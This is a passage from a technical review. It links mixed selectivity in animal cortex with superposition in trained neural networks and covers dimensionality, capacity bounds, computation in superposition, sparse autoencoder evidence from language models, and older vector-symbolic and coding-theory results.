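They then tested whether the population still carried information about a variable when no single neuron was selective for it in the usual sense. To remove selectivity for the task, they added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Without the noise, a decoder's accuracy peaked at nearly 100 percent for the task and both objects. With the noise, its accuracy for the task began at chance but rose towards the original level as the monkey saw more objects.

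The number of conditions may matter here because it limits how accurately a linear readout can identify the task. If every neuron has the same average response in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of the neurons, and no single linear readout can classify every condition correctly. But it can classify all but one correctly if the sum for the remaining condition is far enough on the wrong side of the threshold. Before the first object, there is only one condition per task, and the readout is at chance. With one object, a readout could be right about seven of eight conditions, and with two objects, 23 of 24.

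### What changes when the animal makes a mistake

The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task to analyse, so Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and error trials in the recall task, using 121 neurons. The dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The decoder identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they had seen.

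Subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response preserved the difference between correct and error trials, while subtracting the nonlinear part made it negligible. Changes in average firing rate, variability or the number of trials did not explain the result.

The finding fits the idea that monkeys need nonlinear mixing to turn a memory into the right response, but it does not show that the loss of dimensionality caused the errors. Rigotti and colleagues argued that neurons with strong nonlinear selectivity are more sensitive to influences outside the task. A distraction could therefore disturb the nonlinear responses and separately cause the error. Kaufman and colleagues call for experiments that manipulate mixed selectivity directly.

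Similar evidence comes from mice. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice navigated to a reward whose direction depended on the exclusive-or of a sample cue and a test cue. In the retrosplenial cortex, the average cell carried 86 percent less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice took about as long on error trials, which makes it less likely that they had stopped trying. This result is also a correlation, but it involves the specific combination of variables that the task required.

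### The cost to generalization

A population that can support any classification may generalize poorly. Suppose a readout learns to identify the tone in the left context and must then do so in the right context. Let the change in activity from a low to a high tone be u + v in one context and u − v in the other. The vector u is the part of the response that stays the same, and v is the part that depends on the combination. If u and v are orthogonal, the cosine between the two changes is

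(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²).

With linear mixing, v is zero and the cosine is 1, so a readout trained in one context transfers fully to the other. When u and v have equal lengths, the cosine is 0 and the readout performs at chance in the new context.

If v is half as long as u, the cosine is 0.6. A readout transferred between contexts then keeps 60 percent of its original signal, and another readout can still compute the exclusive-or from v, although that signal is half as strong as the tone signal. Both readouts can therefore work if noise does not hide the weaker signal.

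*The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) studies neurons that randomly mix sources of information. These neurons must respond differently to similar inputs that require different actions, but consistently to noisy versions of the same input. In a simple version of the problem, each neuron fires if a random weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, which determines the fraction of active neurons. The table gives the correlation between two output patterns, assuming the sums are normally distributed. The input correlation is 0.9 for noisy repeats of the same condition and 0.5 for two conditions that share one of their two variables.

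| Fraction of neurons active | Same condition, repeated | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10 percent | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 1 percent | 0.54 | 0.12 |

Raising the threshold separates different conditions but also makes responses to the same condition less consistent. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* makes a similar argument about the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells that represent odours in a fly's brain. With one cell per odour, the fly would miss an odour whenever the cell for that odour failed to respond, and would have no overlap between responses to help it generalize between similar mixtures of chemicals.

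Nonlinear mixing can make a code less vulnerable to noise. Johnston (2020) found that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity led to many fewer decoding errors than populations without mixed selectivity, even with the same number of spikes. One reason is that nonlinear mixing increases the distance between the responses to similar conditions. For example, six on/off variables make 64 conditions. If a linear code divides its variance equally among the variables, changing one variable affects a sixth of the variance. If the code also gives equal variance to every combination of variables, changing one variable affects about half, which roughly triples the squared distance between the two responses. The disadvantage is that the responses to all 64 conditions are then equally far apart, so a single error can affect several variables at once.

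### Evidence for a compromise

In 2020, Silvia Bernardi, Fusi, Daniel Salzman and colleagues published evidence that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex represent task variables in a form that generalizes. Walters (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre frontal cortex*, summarizes their conclusion as an abstract format that promotes generalization and cognitive flexibility. Researchers can test for such a format by training a linear decoder on some conditions and trying it on others, as in the example of the tone. Kaufman and colleagues cite the work as evidence of representations that generalize like linear mixtures, but also list it among observations of nonlinear mixed selectivity in the monkey frontal cortex. An intermediate geometry would produce both properties.

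Researchers can also look for the compromise in single neurons. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* fits each neuron's firing rate with separate effects of two variables, content and state, then tests whether adding an interaction improves the fit. The study links linear mixed neurons to generalization in the basolateral amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the only regions it examined where the representations of both variables generalized.

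The balance may also change with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two models of how neurons respond to colour, shape and their exclusive-or. In the first, selectivity is random and nonlinear, which produces a high-dimensional geometry that supports good discrimination but poor generalization. In the second, selectivity is minimal and structured, and the resulting low-dimensional geometry generalizes well but makes discrimination harder. If training moves neurons from one pattern towards the other, measurements from highly trained animals may not show how the cortex represents an unfamiliar task.

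### Distinct types of neuron, or a continuum?

The same average amount of mixing can come from a few distinct types of neuron or from neurons that all combine the variables differently. Researchers call the first arrangement categorical and the second category-free. To tell them apart, they list how strongly each neuron responds to each variable and check whether these lists form clusters.

David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland reported in 2014 that neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats were category-free, meaning that they did not fall into distinct groups. Such a population is flexible because different brain areas can read it out in different ways. In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues did find distinct clusters in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, during a task in which the reward size changed between blocks of trials. The clusters matched variables such as confidence,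 reward size and overall value. The neurons that projected to the striatum came specifically from the value cluster, which suggests that the clusters are more than a statistical grouping.

The two studies examined different brain areas and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. They also used different versions of a test that compares the angles between neurons' response lists with the angles expected from random mixing. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the version in the 2019 study is less likely to reject random mixing, so the clusters are unlikely to result only from stronger responses to some variables than to others.

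Neurons can form clusters and still show mixed selectivity. In 2021, Hocker and colleagues found clear clusters in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, but they could decode every task variable from every cluster. Kaufman and colleagues suggest applying the same check to the clusters in the 2019 study.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysed recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. In the trials used to measure selectivity, the stimulus appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, and the more likely side changed between blocks. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the stimulus, choice, outcome and movements. To test whether the neurons in an area fell into distinct types, they compared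 how well the neurons clustered with how well random points with the same mean and covariance did.

Only primary sensory areas contained clusters. When Posani and colleagues pooled several areas, clusters appeared that reflected the large-scale organization of the brain, so there was more specialization between areas than within them. But the task did not vary reward size, so it could not have revealed a group of neurons dedicated to that variable. The eight variables also explained only about 16 percent of the variance in an average neuron's activity, so neurons could still fall into types defined by something else.

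Clustering limits dimensionality, because neurons with identical responses add no new dimensions. In line with this, the number of dimensions needed to account for most of the variation in activity increased from sensory to cognitive areas. Recordings from six cortical areas in monkeys sorting images into categories showed the opposite trend, with lower dimensionality where the categories were more abstract. The discrepancy may come from the tasks, since sorting images requires ignoring most of the differences between the images.

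Posani and colleagues also found that a linear readout could perform more than 90 percent of the possible classifications in every area. This level is fairly easy to reach, because by Cover's formula 16 weights are enough to realize 95 percent of the dichotomies of 24 patterns in general position. A readout can also use dimensions that contribute little to the variation, if noise is low enough. Areas with rather different geometries can therefore all come close to the maximum.

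### Expansion and compression

A mixed-selective neuron resembles a polysemantic neuron, a unit in an artificial network that responds to several apparently unrelated features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) explicitly connect the two in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They define superposition as a linear encoding of more features than there are neurons, and note that it typically produces mixed selectivity.

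Mixed responses do not imply superposition, which compresses many features into fewer dimensions. In the experiment by Rigotti and colleagues, mixing expanded three variables into many dimensions. The activity of hundreds of neurons spanned up to 24 dimensions, compared with at most eight for a linear code.

| | Expansion by nonlinear mixing | Compression by superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Items and dimensions | More dimensions than a linear code of the variables would have | Fewer dimensions than features |
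| Response of a neuron | Depends on combinations of variables | Weighted sum of separate features |
| Main benefit | More classifications for a linear readout | More features in the same population |
| Main cost | Poorer generalization | Crosstalk between features |

Superposition, as Liu and colleagues define it, is linear mixed selectivity. In the prefrontal cortex, nonlinear responses received the most attention. Both processes produce neurons that respond to several things, so we cannot tell which is at work by looking at a single neuron.

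Mixed selectivity may not indicate a coding strategy. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated reservoir, a type of network with random internal connections. The responses of about 99.9 percent of its 1,000 units depended on a combination of the animal's choice and the phase of the task. Random connections and nonlinear units produce such responses without being trained to do so.

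The same population can expand the representation of individual variables while compressing the set of their combinations. The working memory in DCPS mixes three letters nonlinearly, so its code has far more dimensions than a linear code for the letters would need. But it has fewer units than there are possible triples, so it also compresses the set of triples. A cortical area might do the same. Twenty on/off variables have about a million combinations, which could easily exceed the number of neurons in a small region.

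### What recordings would show compression?

The most direct evidence for superposition would be a population of neurons that represents more separately decodable features than its activity has dimensions. An experiment with 24 conditions cannot provide this, because its average activity patterns span at most 24 dimensions, far fewer than the number of neurons in the brain. The experimenter would have to vary more features than the population has neurons, in many combinations, and show that the features could be decoded when only a few were present.

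Recording only part of a population can make an area appear to use superposition when it does not. If an area uses a million neurons to represent 10,000 features in orthogonal directions, a sample of 1,000 neurons will contain fewer neurons than features. To rule out this error, researchers would need to record nearly the whole population, or show that its dimensionality levels off below the number of features as they record more neurons.

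That limit may be hard to reach in the cortex. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that responses to natural scenes vary along dimensions spanning nearly four orders of magnitude, with variance falling steadily from one dimension to the next. Recording every neuron would be more feasible in a small structure such as a fly's mushroom body, but an experimenter would still need more than 2,000 separate odour features to exceed the number of Kenyon cells.

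Comparing animals could provide further evidence. Liu and colleagues show that if two networks encode the same features with independent random weights, a standard measure of similarity between their activity roughly equals the number of neurons divided by the total number of neurons and features, or about 0.09 for 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features. The similarity should rise sharply if researchers first recover the features from each network and then compare those. Liu and colleagues did find higher similarity between recovered features in pretrained vision and language models. In brains, the comparison would again require nearly complete recordings, because sampling only a few neurons from each animal can also make shared features look different.

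Crosstalk can be used to test for superposition without counting. If features share directions, errors in reading out one feature should become more common as more of the others are present. Neurons that inhibit one another could also make crowded scenes harder to decode, so the pattern of errors would be more informative than their frequency. Under superposition, an animal should confuse features whose directions overlap, even if the features are otherwise unrelated.

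## Superposition in trained neural networks

Researchers can read the activity of every unit in an artificial network exactly, whereas nearly complete recordings of a brain are hard to get. They can also train small networks on synthetic data, so that they know which features the data contains. Most of the modern theory of superposition comes from studies of such networks.

### Overlap and recovery

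In this theory, a feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and its value is zero when the property is absent. Each feature has a direction, which is a vector of N numbers. The network's activity is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues. A set of features is in superposition if

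1. the direction of each feature overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder, meaning a rule for calculating feature values from the activity, recovers every feature to within a stated tolerance.

The tolerance applies to R², the proportion of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. R² is 1 when the decoder recovers the feature perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the feature's average value.

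The first condition concerns directions because units can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, even in a network without superposition. Suppose unit 1 carries feature A and unit 2 carries feature B. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so a linear readout recovers each feature without crosstalk.

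The second condition rules out directions so crowded that no decoder could separate the features. Neither condition requires more features than dimensions, but when M exceeds N, some directions must overlap.

### Two features in one dimension

Whether features count as recoverable can depend entirely on the decoder. Suppose two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single unit has activation h = f₁ − f₂. The features' directions are then +1 and −1.

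One possible decoder uses the ReLU, a function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. It reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and the decoder misses both. Each feature therefore has an average squared error of p². Its variance is p(1−p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p).

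With p = 0.05, R² is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only scale h and add a constant. Half the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so R² cannot exceed ½ for either feature, however rare they are. A low R² from a linear decoder therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

The alternative to sharing the unit is to use it only for f₁ and always report 0 for f₂. This gives a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared unit, so sharing is better when p is below ½. Reporting the average value of f₂ instead of 0 would lower the alternative's error to p(1−p), and sharing with the ReLU decoder would then be better only when p is below ⅓.

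### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked whether training would find such arrangements without help. Each of their M features is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the feature vector x into N units and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

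The columns of W are the feature directions, and the readout uses the same directions. The bias b is a constant added to each output. Training minimizes the sum over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the N most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. When five features share two units and are usually present, the network again keeps only the two most important. When each is absent 80 percent of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

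When only feature i is present, with a value of 1, the readout for another feature j should be 0 but is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ). If the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is negative, the ReLU removes the error, whereas in a linear network negative overlap causes as much error as positive overlap. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it weakens the true signal. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each direction overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. A bias of −0.31 reduces all four wrong readouts to 0 but also lowers the correct one from 1 to 0.69, and the network compensates by lengthening its weight vectors.

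The trained networks often settled into a few regular shapes. The last column of the table gives each feature's share of a dimension.

| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Overlaps | Share of a dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | Positive and negative | 3/8 |

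The first three shapes have only negative overlaps, so they reconstruct any single feature exactly. They fail when several features occur together. Three equal features in the triangle add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish them from an empty input.

In Elhage and colleagues' model, features that never occur together tended to take opposite directions, while those that always occur together tended to be at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly specific to their model. Later work by Shi and colleagues supports this, reporting that other losses and correlated data produce large blocks, clusters and cycles instead.

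### How much overlap is unavoidable

If all M directions have length 1, their squared overlaps add up to at least

M(M − N)/N,

counting each pair twice. To see why, put all the dot products in an M-by-M table. Each direction's product with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to M. The diagonal sum also equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, and at most N of these are not zero because the directions lie in N dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the squares of the eigenvalues, whose sum is smallest when all N are equal to M/N. That minimum is M²/N, and subtracting the M squares on the diagonal leaves the formula. For the pentagon it gives 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, which the pentagon's overlaps match exactly.

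Random directions come close to the smallest possible average squared overlap. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is 0.0009, while random directions average 0.001.

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how a network divides its dimensions among features. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (sum over all j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²), including j = i.

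A feature's capacity equals 1 if its direction is at right angles to every other feature's direction, and falls as other directions overlap with it. Capacity is the same quantity as the share of a dimension in the table above. The capacities of all the features add up to at most N. In the random code for 10,000 features, each has a capacity of about 0.09, and together they use about 910 of the 1,000 dimensions.

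Scherlis and colleagues also showed that, in a model with a quadratic loss, whether sharing dimensions minimizes the loss depends on the features' kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average square. If kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If it is below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 1/p, so such features share dimensions only if they are present less than a third of the time.

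Capacity describes the directions but does not measure how well a decoder performs. For example, the triangle gives each feature a high capacity, two thirds of a dimension, but cannot represent all three features at once.

### How many dimensions recovery takes

Several theorems state how many dimensions are enough when at most k of M features are present. Their bounds differ because they assume different decoders and inputs.

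Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics from the 2000s, uses the most powerful of the three decoders. Of all the feature vectors that would produce the observed activity, it chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable random directions, it exactly recovers every combination of up to k features if N is of order k·log(M/k). But it must solve an optimization problem for each input, whereas the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums.

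In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) required a fixed linear readout to recover each feature with an error below ε, for every combination of up to k features with values between −1 and 1. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough. This limit is proportional to 1/k, as in the guarantee that Thomas and colleagues proved for sums of patterns. Random directions satisfy it when N is of order k²·log M.

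Proving that no design does much better was harder. A readout vector can differ from its feature's direction, so the direction for "cat" can overlap heavily with the direction for "happy" as long as the readout for "cat" is at right angles to the direction for "happy". Showing that some directions must overlap is therefore not enough. Garg and colleagues instead considered the table of every readout's response to every feature. If N is too small, any large group of features must include a pair with substantial crosstalk. A theorem about graphs then implies that there are many such pairs, and that some readout receives crosstalk from k features, all with the same sign. N must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(M/k), if k is small enough compared with M. Adding a bias and a threshold to the readout hardly changes this limit.

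*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the toy model's own ReLU decoder with features that are either on or off. In one example, 50 directions share 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. When three features are present, an absent feature's readout is at most 3/7 and a present feature's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between these values classifies every feature correctly. When four are present, an absent feature's readout can reach 4/7 and a present feature's can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so correct decoding is guaranteed only for up to three features. However, the paper shows a particular set of six that the decoder reads correctly.

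Such guarantees for every combination generally hold only up to about √N features. When the features present are chosen at random, the decoder almost always works for k up to order N/log M, provided the directions are spread evenly and no pair overlaps much.

| Decoder | Inputs | Dimensions needed (order) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | Every combination of k features | k·log(M/k) |
| Fixed linear readout | Every combination of k features, values between −1 and 1 | between (k²/log k)·log(M/k) and k²·log M |
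| ReLU with a bias | Random on/off features, k present on average | k·log M |

Since a threshold hardly helps when every combination must work, the saving in the last row comes from allowing failure on rare, unlucky combinations.

The constants matter too. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with a 1 percent risk of any error, the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantees success for only about 3.6 features on average, even if the directions overlap as little as possible. A normal approximation allows about 11.

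### Why computing costs more than storing

A network must also compute new features from the ones it already represents. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the standard test of this, the Universal-AND problem. A layer of ReLU units receives M binary inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and a linear readout must be able to recover the logical AND of every pair of inputs from the layer's output.

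Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, posed the problem and found a solution that needs far fewer units than there are pairs. Each unit receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it stays off unless at least two of its inputs are on. To read "A and B", the network averages all the units connected to both A and B. The average is 1 if both are on and 0 if only one is. Other active inputs add an error when they connect to the same units, but this is rare if few inputs are on. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of units grows roughly as √M.

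Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for computing in superposition. They considered a network design whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs, in any order. A million ANDs have 1,000,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold about 18.5 million bits. If the only adjustable part is one N-by-N layer with 8 bits per weight, N must be about 1,500. Storing the answer takes far fewer units, about 130 for a 1 percent risk of a false alarm, because at most one of the million ANDs is true when two inputs are on.

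In general, storing R features requires on the order of log R dimensions when few are present, but computing them in this sense requires at least √(R·log R). Adler and Shavit's construction needs about √R·log R. The smaller width that Hänni and colleagues found is consistent with this lower bound because their network always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't need to specify which pairs to compute.

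Training may not find such solutions. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and others trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply the ReLU function to 100 separate features, and it outperformed a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and others later traced the advantage to the network's fixed embedding, which had mixed a linear component into the task. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

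Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that the result depends on the loss. When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them, using five to seven units for each feature and each unit for 10 to 12 features. A fourth-power loss penalizes one error of 1 as much as 16 errors of ½, so dropping a feature adds a lot to the loss. Both experiments used small networks and a simple task, so they do not show how common this sharing of units is in large models.

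### Evidence from language models

Researchers don't know a trained language model's features in advance, so they must estimate the features' directions from the model's activity. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's activity vectors by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the activity of the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activity. Many directions had a recognizable meaning. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures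 of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Changing the activity along a direction often changed the model's output to match that direction's meaning.

The directions that Templeton and colleagues found are consistent with superposition, but their number is not a count of the model's features, because the researchers chose the size of the dictionary. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the directions were never active in 10 million tokens. The remaining directions still number nearly 12 million, far more than the layer's plausible number of dimensions. Up to 35 percent of the variance remained unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues say they lack a rigorous way to check whether the directions capture the model's computations.

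If we take the figure of 300 active features out of 34 million at face value and set the unknown constants to 1, the formula for random inputs gives about 5,000 dimensions, a realistic width for a large model. The formula for a linear readout that works on every combination of features gives about 1.6 million. The proof that a linear readout needs nearly that many dimensions does not cover this many active features, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with a model that can read typical combinations of its features but not every combination.

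If directions are spread out evenly in a model of width N, their average squared overlap is about 1/N, so errors from crosstalk should fall in proportion to 1/N. Shi and colleagues report that Yizhou Liu and others compared open language models and found that the loss fell as N to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. But the analysis treated each token as a feature and measured overlap only in the final layer, which selects the next token, so the match does not show that crosstalk causes the loss elsewhere in the network.

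### Polysemantic units without pressure for space

Polysemantic neurons were the original reason for proposing superposition, but they are weak evidence for it. They can also result from the rotation described above, or arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many units as features, so every feature could have had its own unit. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity then kept those features on that unit. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

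The measurements can also be misleading. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may appear to respond to several concepts because one word expresses them all. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks might be responding to the word "bank". Even random directions can look meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the texts that most strongly activated a random direction shared a coherent theme about as often as the texts that most strongly activated a trained neuron.

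### What a sparse autoencoder finds

The last result is also a reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained some whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a high score does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

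There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders recover a network's true features. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activity, and under the assumptions of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the best solution matches the true features only if they are extremely sparse. An autoencoder may also split one feature among several directions, or mix parts of several features in one direction, which researchers call hedging. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that both errors can happen in small and large dictionaries, and that they result from features often occurring together, which common features can do even if they are uncorrelated.

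Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested the idea that training arranges directions efficiently. They calculated the average squared crosstalk under the best possible linear readout and compared it with the minimum for the given numbers of features and dimensions. Random directions came within 0.05 percent of the minimum, so crosstalk near the minimum is not evidence of learning. In 40 released sets of directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, crosstalk was 0.6 to 20 percent above the minimum.

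Borobia and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a copy of a language model with random weights. Crosstalk stayed within 0.7 percent of the minimum in all ten layers they tested, so the excess in trained models seems to come from something the models learned rather than from the method of fitting a dictionary. Learned features are related to one another, so their directions might well be less evenly spread than random ones. But the measurement uses only the directions, so it cannot show whether each one corresponds to a feature that the model uses.

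## Which early results anticipate superposition theory

In superposition theory, a network's activity is h = Wx, where x lists the feature values and the columns of W are the feature directions. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) uses the same form for composites in the family that includes Gayler's scheme. There, x is a list of M zeros and ones that marks which items are present, and the columns of the matrix are the random patterns in the codebook. A Bloom filter also has this form if every entry of the product above 1 is replaced with 1.

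Superposition theory and the older work therefore share an equation. But the older researchers usually chose their patterns and knew the codebook, so it is unclear how much of what they proved applies to a trained network.

### Is the capacity law the same?

Suppose that 10 items out of 10,000 are present, and that a 1 percent risk of error is acceptable.

| Scheme | Dimensions needed (N) | With k = 10, M = 10,000, ε = 0.01 | Criterion for success |
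|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol memory with random receptors | e·k·ln(M/ε) | about 375 | No ghost anywhere in the codebook |
| Sum of role–filler pairs | 4k·ln(M/ε) | about 550 | Right filler for one known role |
| Sum read by a ReLU with a bias | 8k·ln(M/ε) | about 1,100 | Every item correctly marked present or absent |
| Sparse optimization | C·k·ln(M/k) | 69 × C | Exact values for every combination of ten |

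The ReLU row describes the modern decoder with random directions, on/off features and a bias of −½. This decoder is also the old test for whether an item is in a sum, with a threshold halfway between 0 and 1. The formula gives an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed, and a normal approximation gives about 900. Finding a filler takes fewer dimensions because exactly one candidate is right, so the network can compare the candidates with one another instead of with a fixed threshold.

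All four formulas grow in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors. The older ones contain ln(M/ε) where the sparse optimization formula has ln(M/k), and part of this difference comes from how many errors are allowed. If a symbol memory may produce as many ghosts as it has stored symbols, ε becomes k and the formula becomes e·k·ln(M/k), or about 190 units.

Sparse optimization recovers numerical values and works for every combination, so its criterion is the strictest. The constant C depends on the directions and the exact guarantee, so the formula alone doesn't show that sparse optimization needs the fewest dimensions. With these numbers, it needs fewer dimensions than the symbol memory only if C is below 5.4, and fewer than the sum of pairs only if C is below 8.

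The number of possible sets determines the minimum number of units any decoder needs. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of 10 items, so identifying one takes 111 bits and at least 111 on/off units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's random receptors use 3.4 times that many. If the code is instead a sum of ten patterns of +1s and −1s, each unit's total carries at most 2.7 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 41 units.

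Trained directions may come fairly close to such limits. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compress sparse features and then recover them. The decoder computed a linear readout for every feature and kept the k largest. Recovery stayed accurate down to about k·ln(M/k) dimensions, which would be 69 here, but they measured accuracy with an average that tolerates small errors.

For random patterns, published estimates agree with the older formula for role–filler pairs. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) estimates that a sum of 20 vectors needs between 350 and 900 dimensions if there are 1,000 other vectors to confuse them with. For 100 vectors and 100,000 others, it estimates 2,500 to 7,000. With a 1 percent risk of error, the formula gives about 920 and 6,400 dimensions for these two cases, close to the upper estimates.

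The number of dimensions needed depends on the task as much as on the encoding scheme. Clarkson and colleagues prove that testing whether one item is in a set of k needs on the order of k·log(M/δ) dimensions for M such tests, where δ is the probability of any error. Counting exactly how many items two sets share needs a number of dimensions proportional to the product of their sizes, so for two sets of ten, k in the formula becomes 100.

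Older capacity results usually fix k, the number of items present at once, and M, the total number of items, can then grow exponentially with the dimension N. Elhage and colleagues point out that the growth is no longer exponential if each feature is present with a fixed probability, because k then grows with M. Sparse recovery allows a number of features proportional to N, at a ratio that depends on how rare they are. If each feature is present one time in a thousand and the constant C in the sparse recovery bound is 1, the limit is about 145 features per dimension. The older theory also loses its exponential growth when k increases with M. With features equally rare, its formula for role–filler pairs gives about 18 features per dimension when M is 10,000 and 14 when M is a million.

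### Do guarantees cost the same?

All but the last formula in the table allow failure on rare, unlucky combinations. Ruling them out makes N grow roughly with k² in both traditions. A cover-free code, in which no k patterns can produce a ghost, needs at least on the order of k²·log M/log k units. Garg and colleagues' fixed linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(M/k) dimensions when k is small compared with M. In both cases, an adversary can choose k items whose overlaps with another item all add up.

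The modern result therefore has a close precedent in coding theory. It differs in that a linear readout can use negative weights and must recover graded values to within a tolerance, so Garg and colleagues needed a different proof.

A better decoder also helps when patterns are summed, but not when they are combined by OR. Suppose nine patterns in an OR memory together cover every unit of a tenth. The nine alone and all ten together produce the same composite, so no decoder can distinguish them. Identifying every set of up to k items therefore requires a code in which no k − 1 patterns can produce a ghost, and the square law applies with any decoder. In a sum, adding the tenth pattern changes the total, and sparse optimization can use that difference to recover every set of up to k items with only about k·log(M/k) dimensions.

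### Is interference removed in the same way?

A ReLU with a negative bias works much like a threshold in Willshaw's network. Both filter out small amounts of crosstalk, and for on/off features they can classify each item identically. They differ on graded features. With a bias of −½, the output doubled and no crosstalk, a ReLU maps 1 to 1, 0.75 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0, while a threshold would map each of these values to either 1 or 0.

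Trained toy models also use negative overlap, because the ReLU removes the errors it causes. The symbol memories have no equivalent, since patterns of 0s and 1s cannot overlap negatively. Random patterns of +1s and −1s overlap negatively about half the time, but only by chance.

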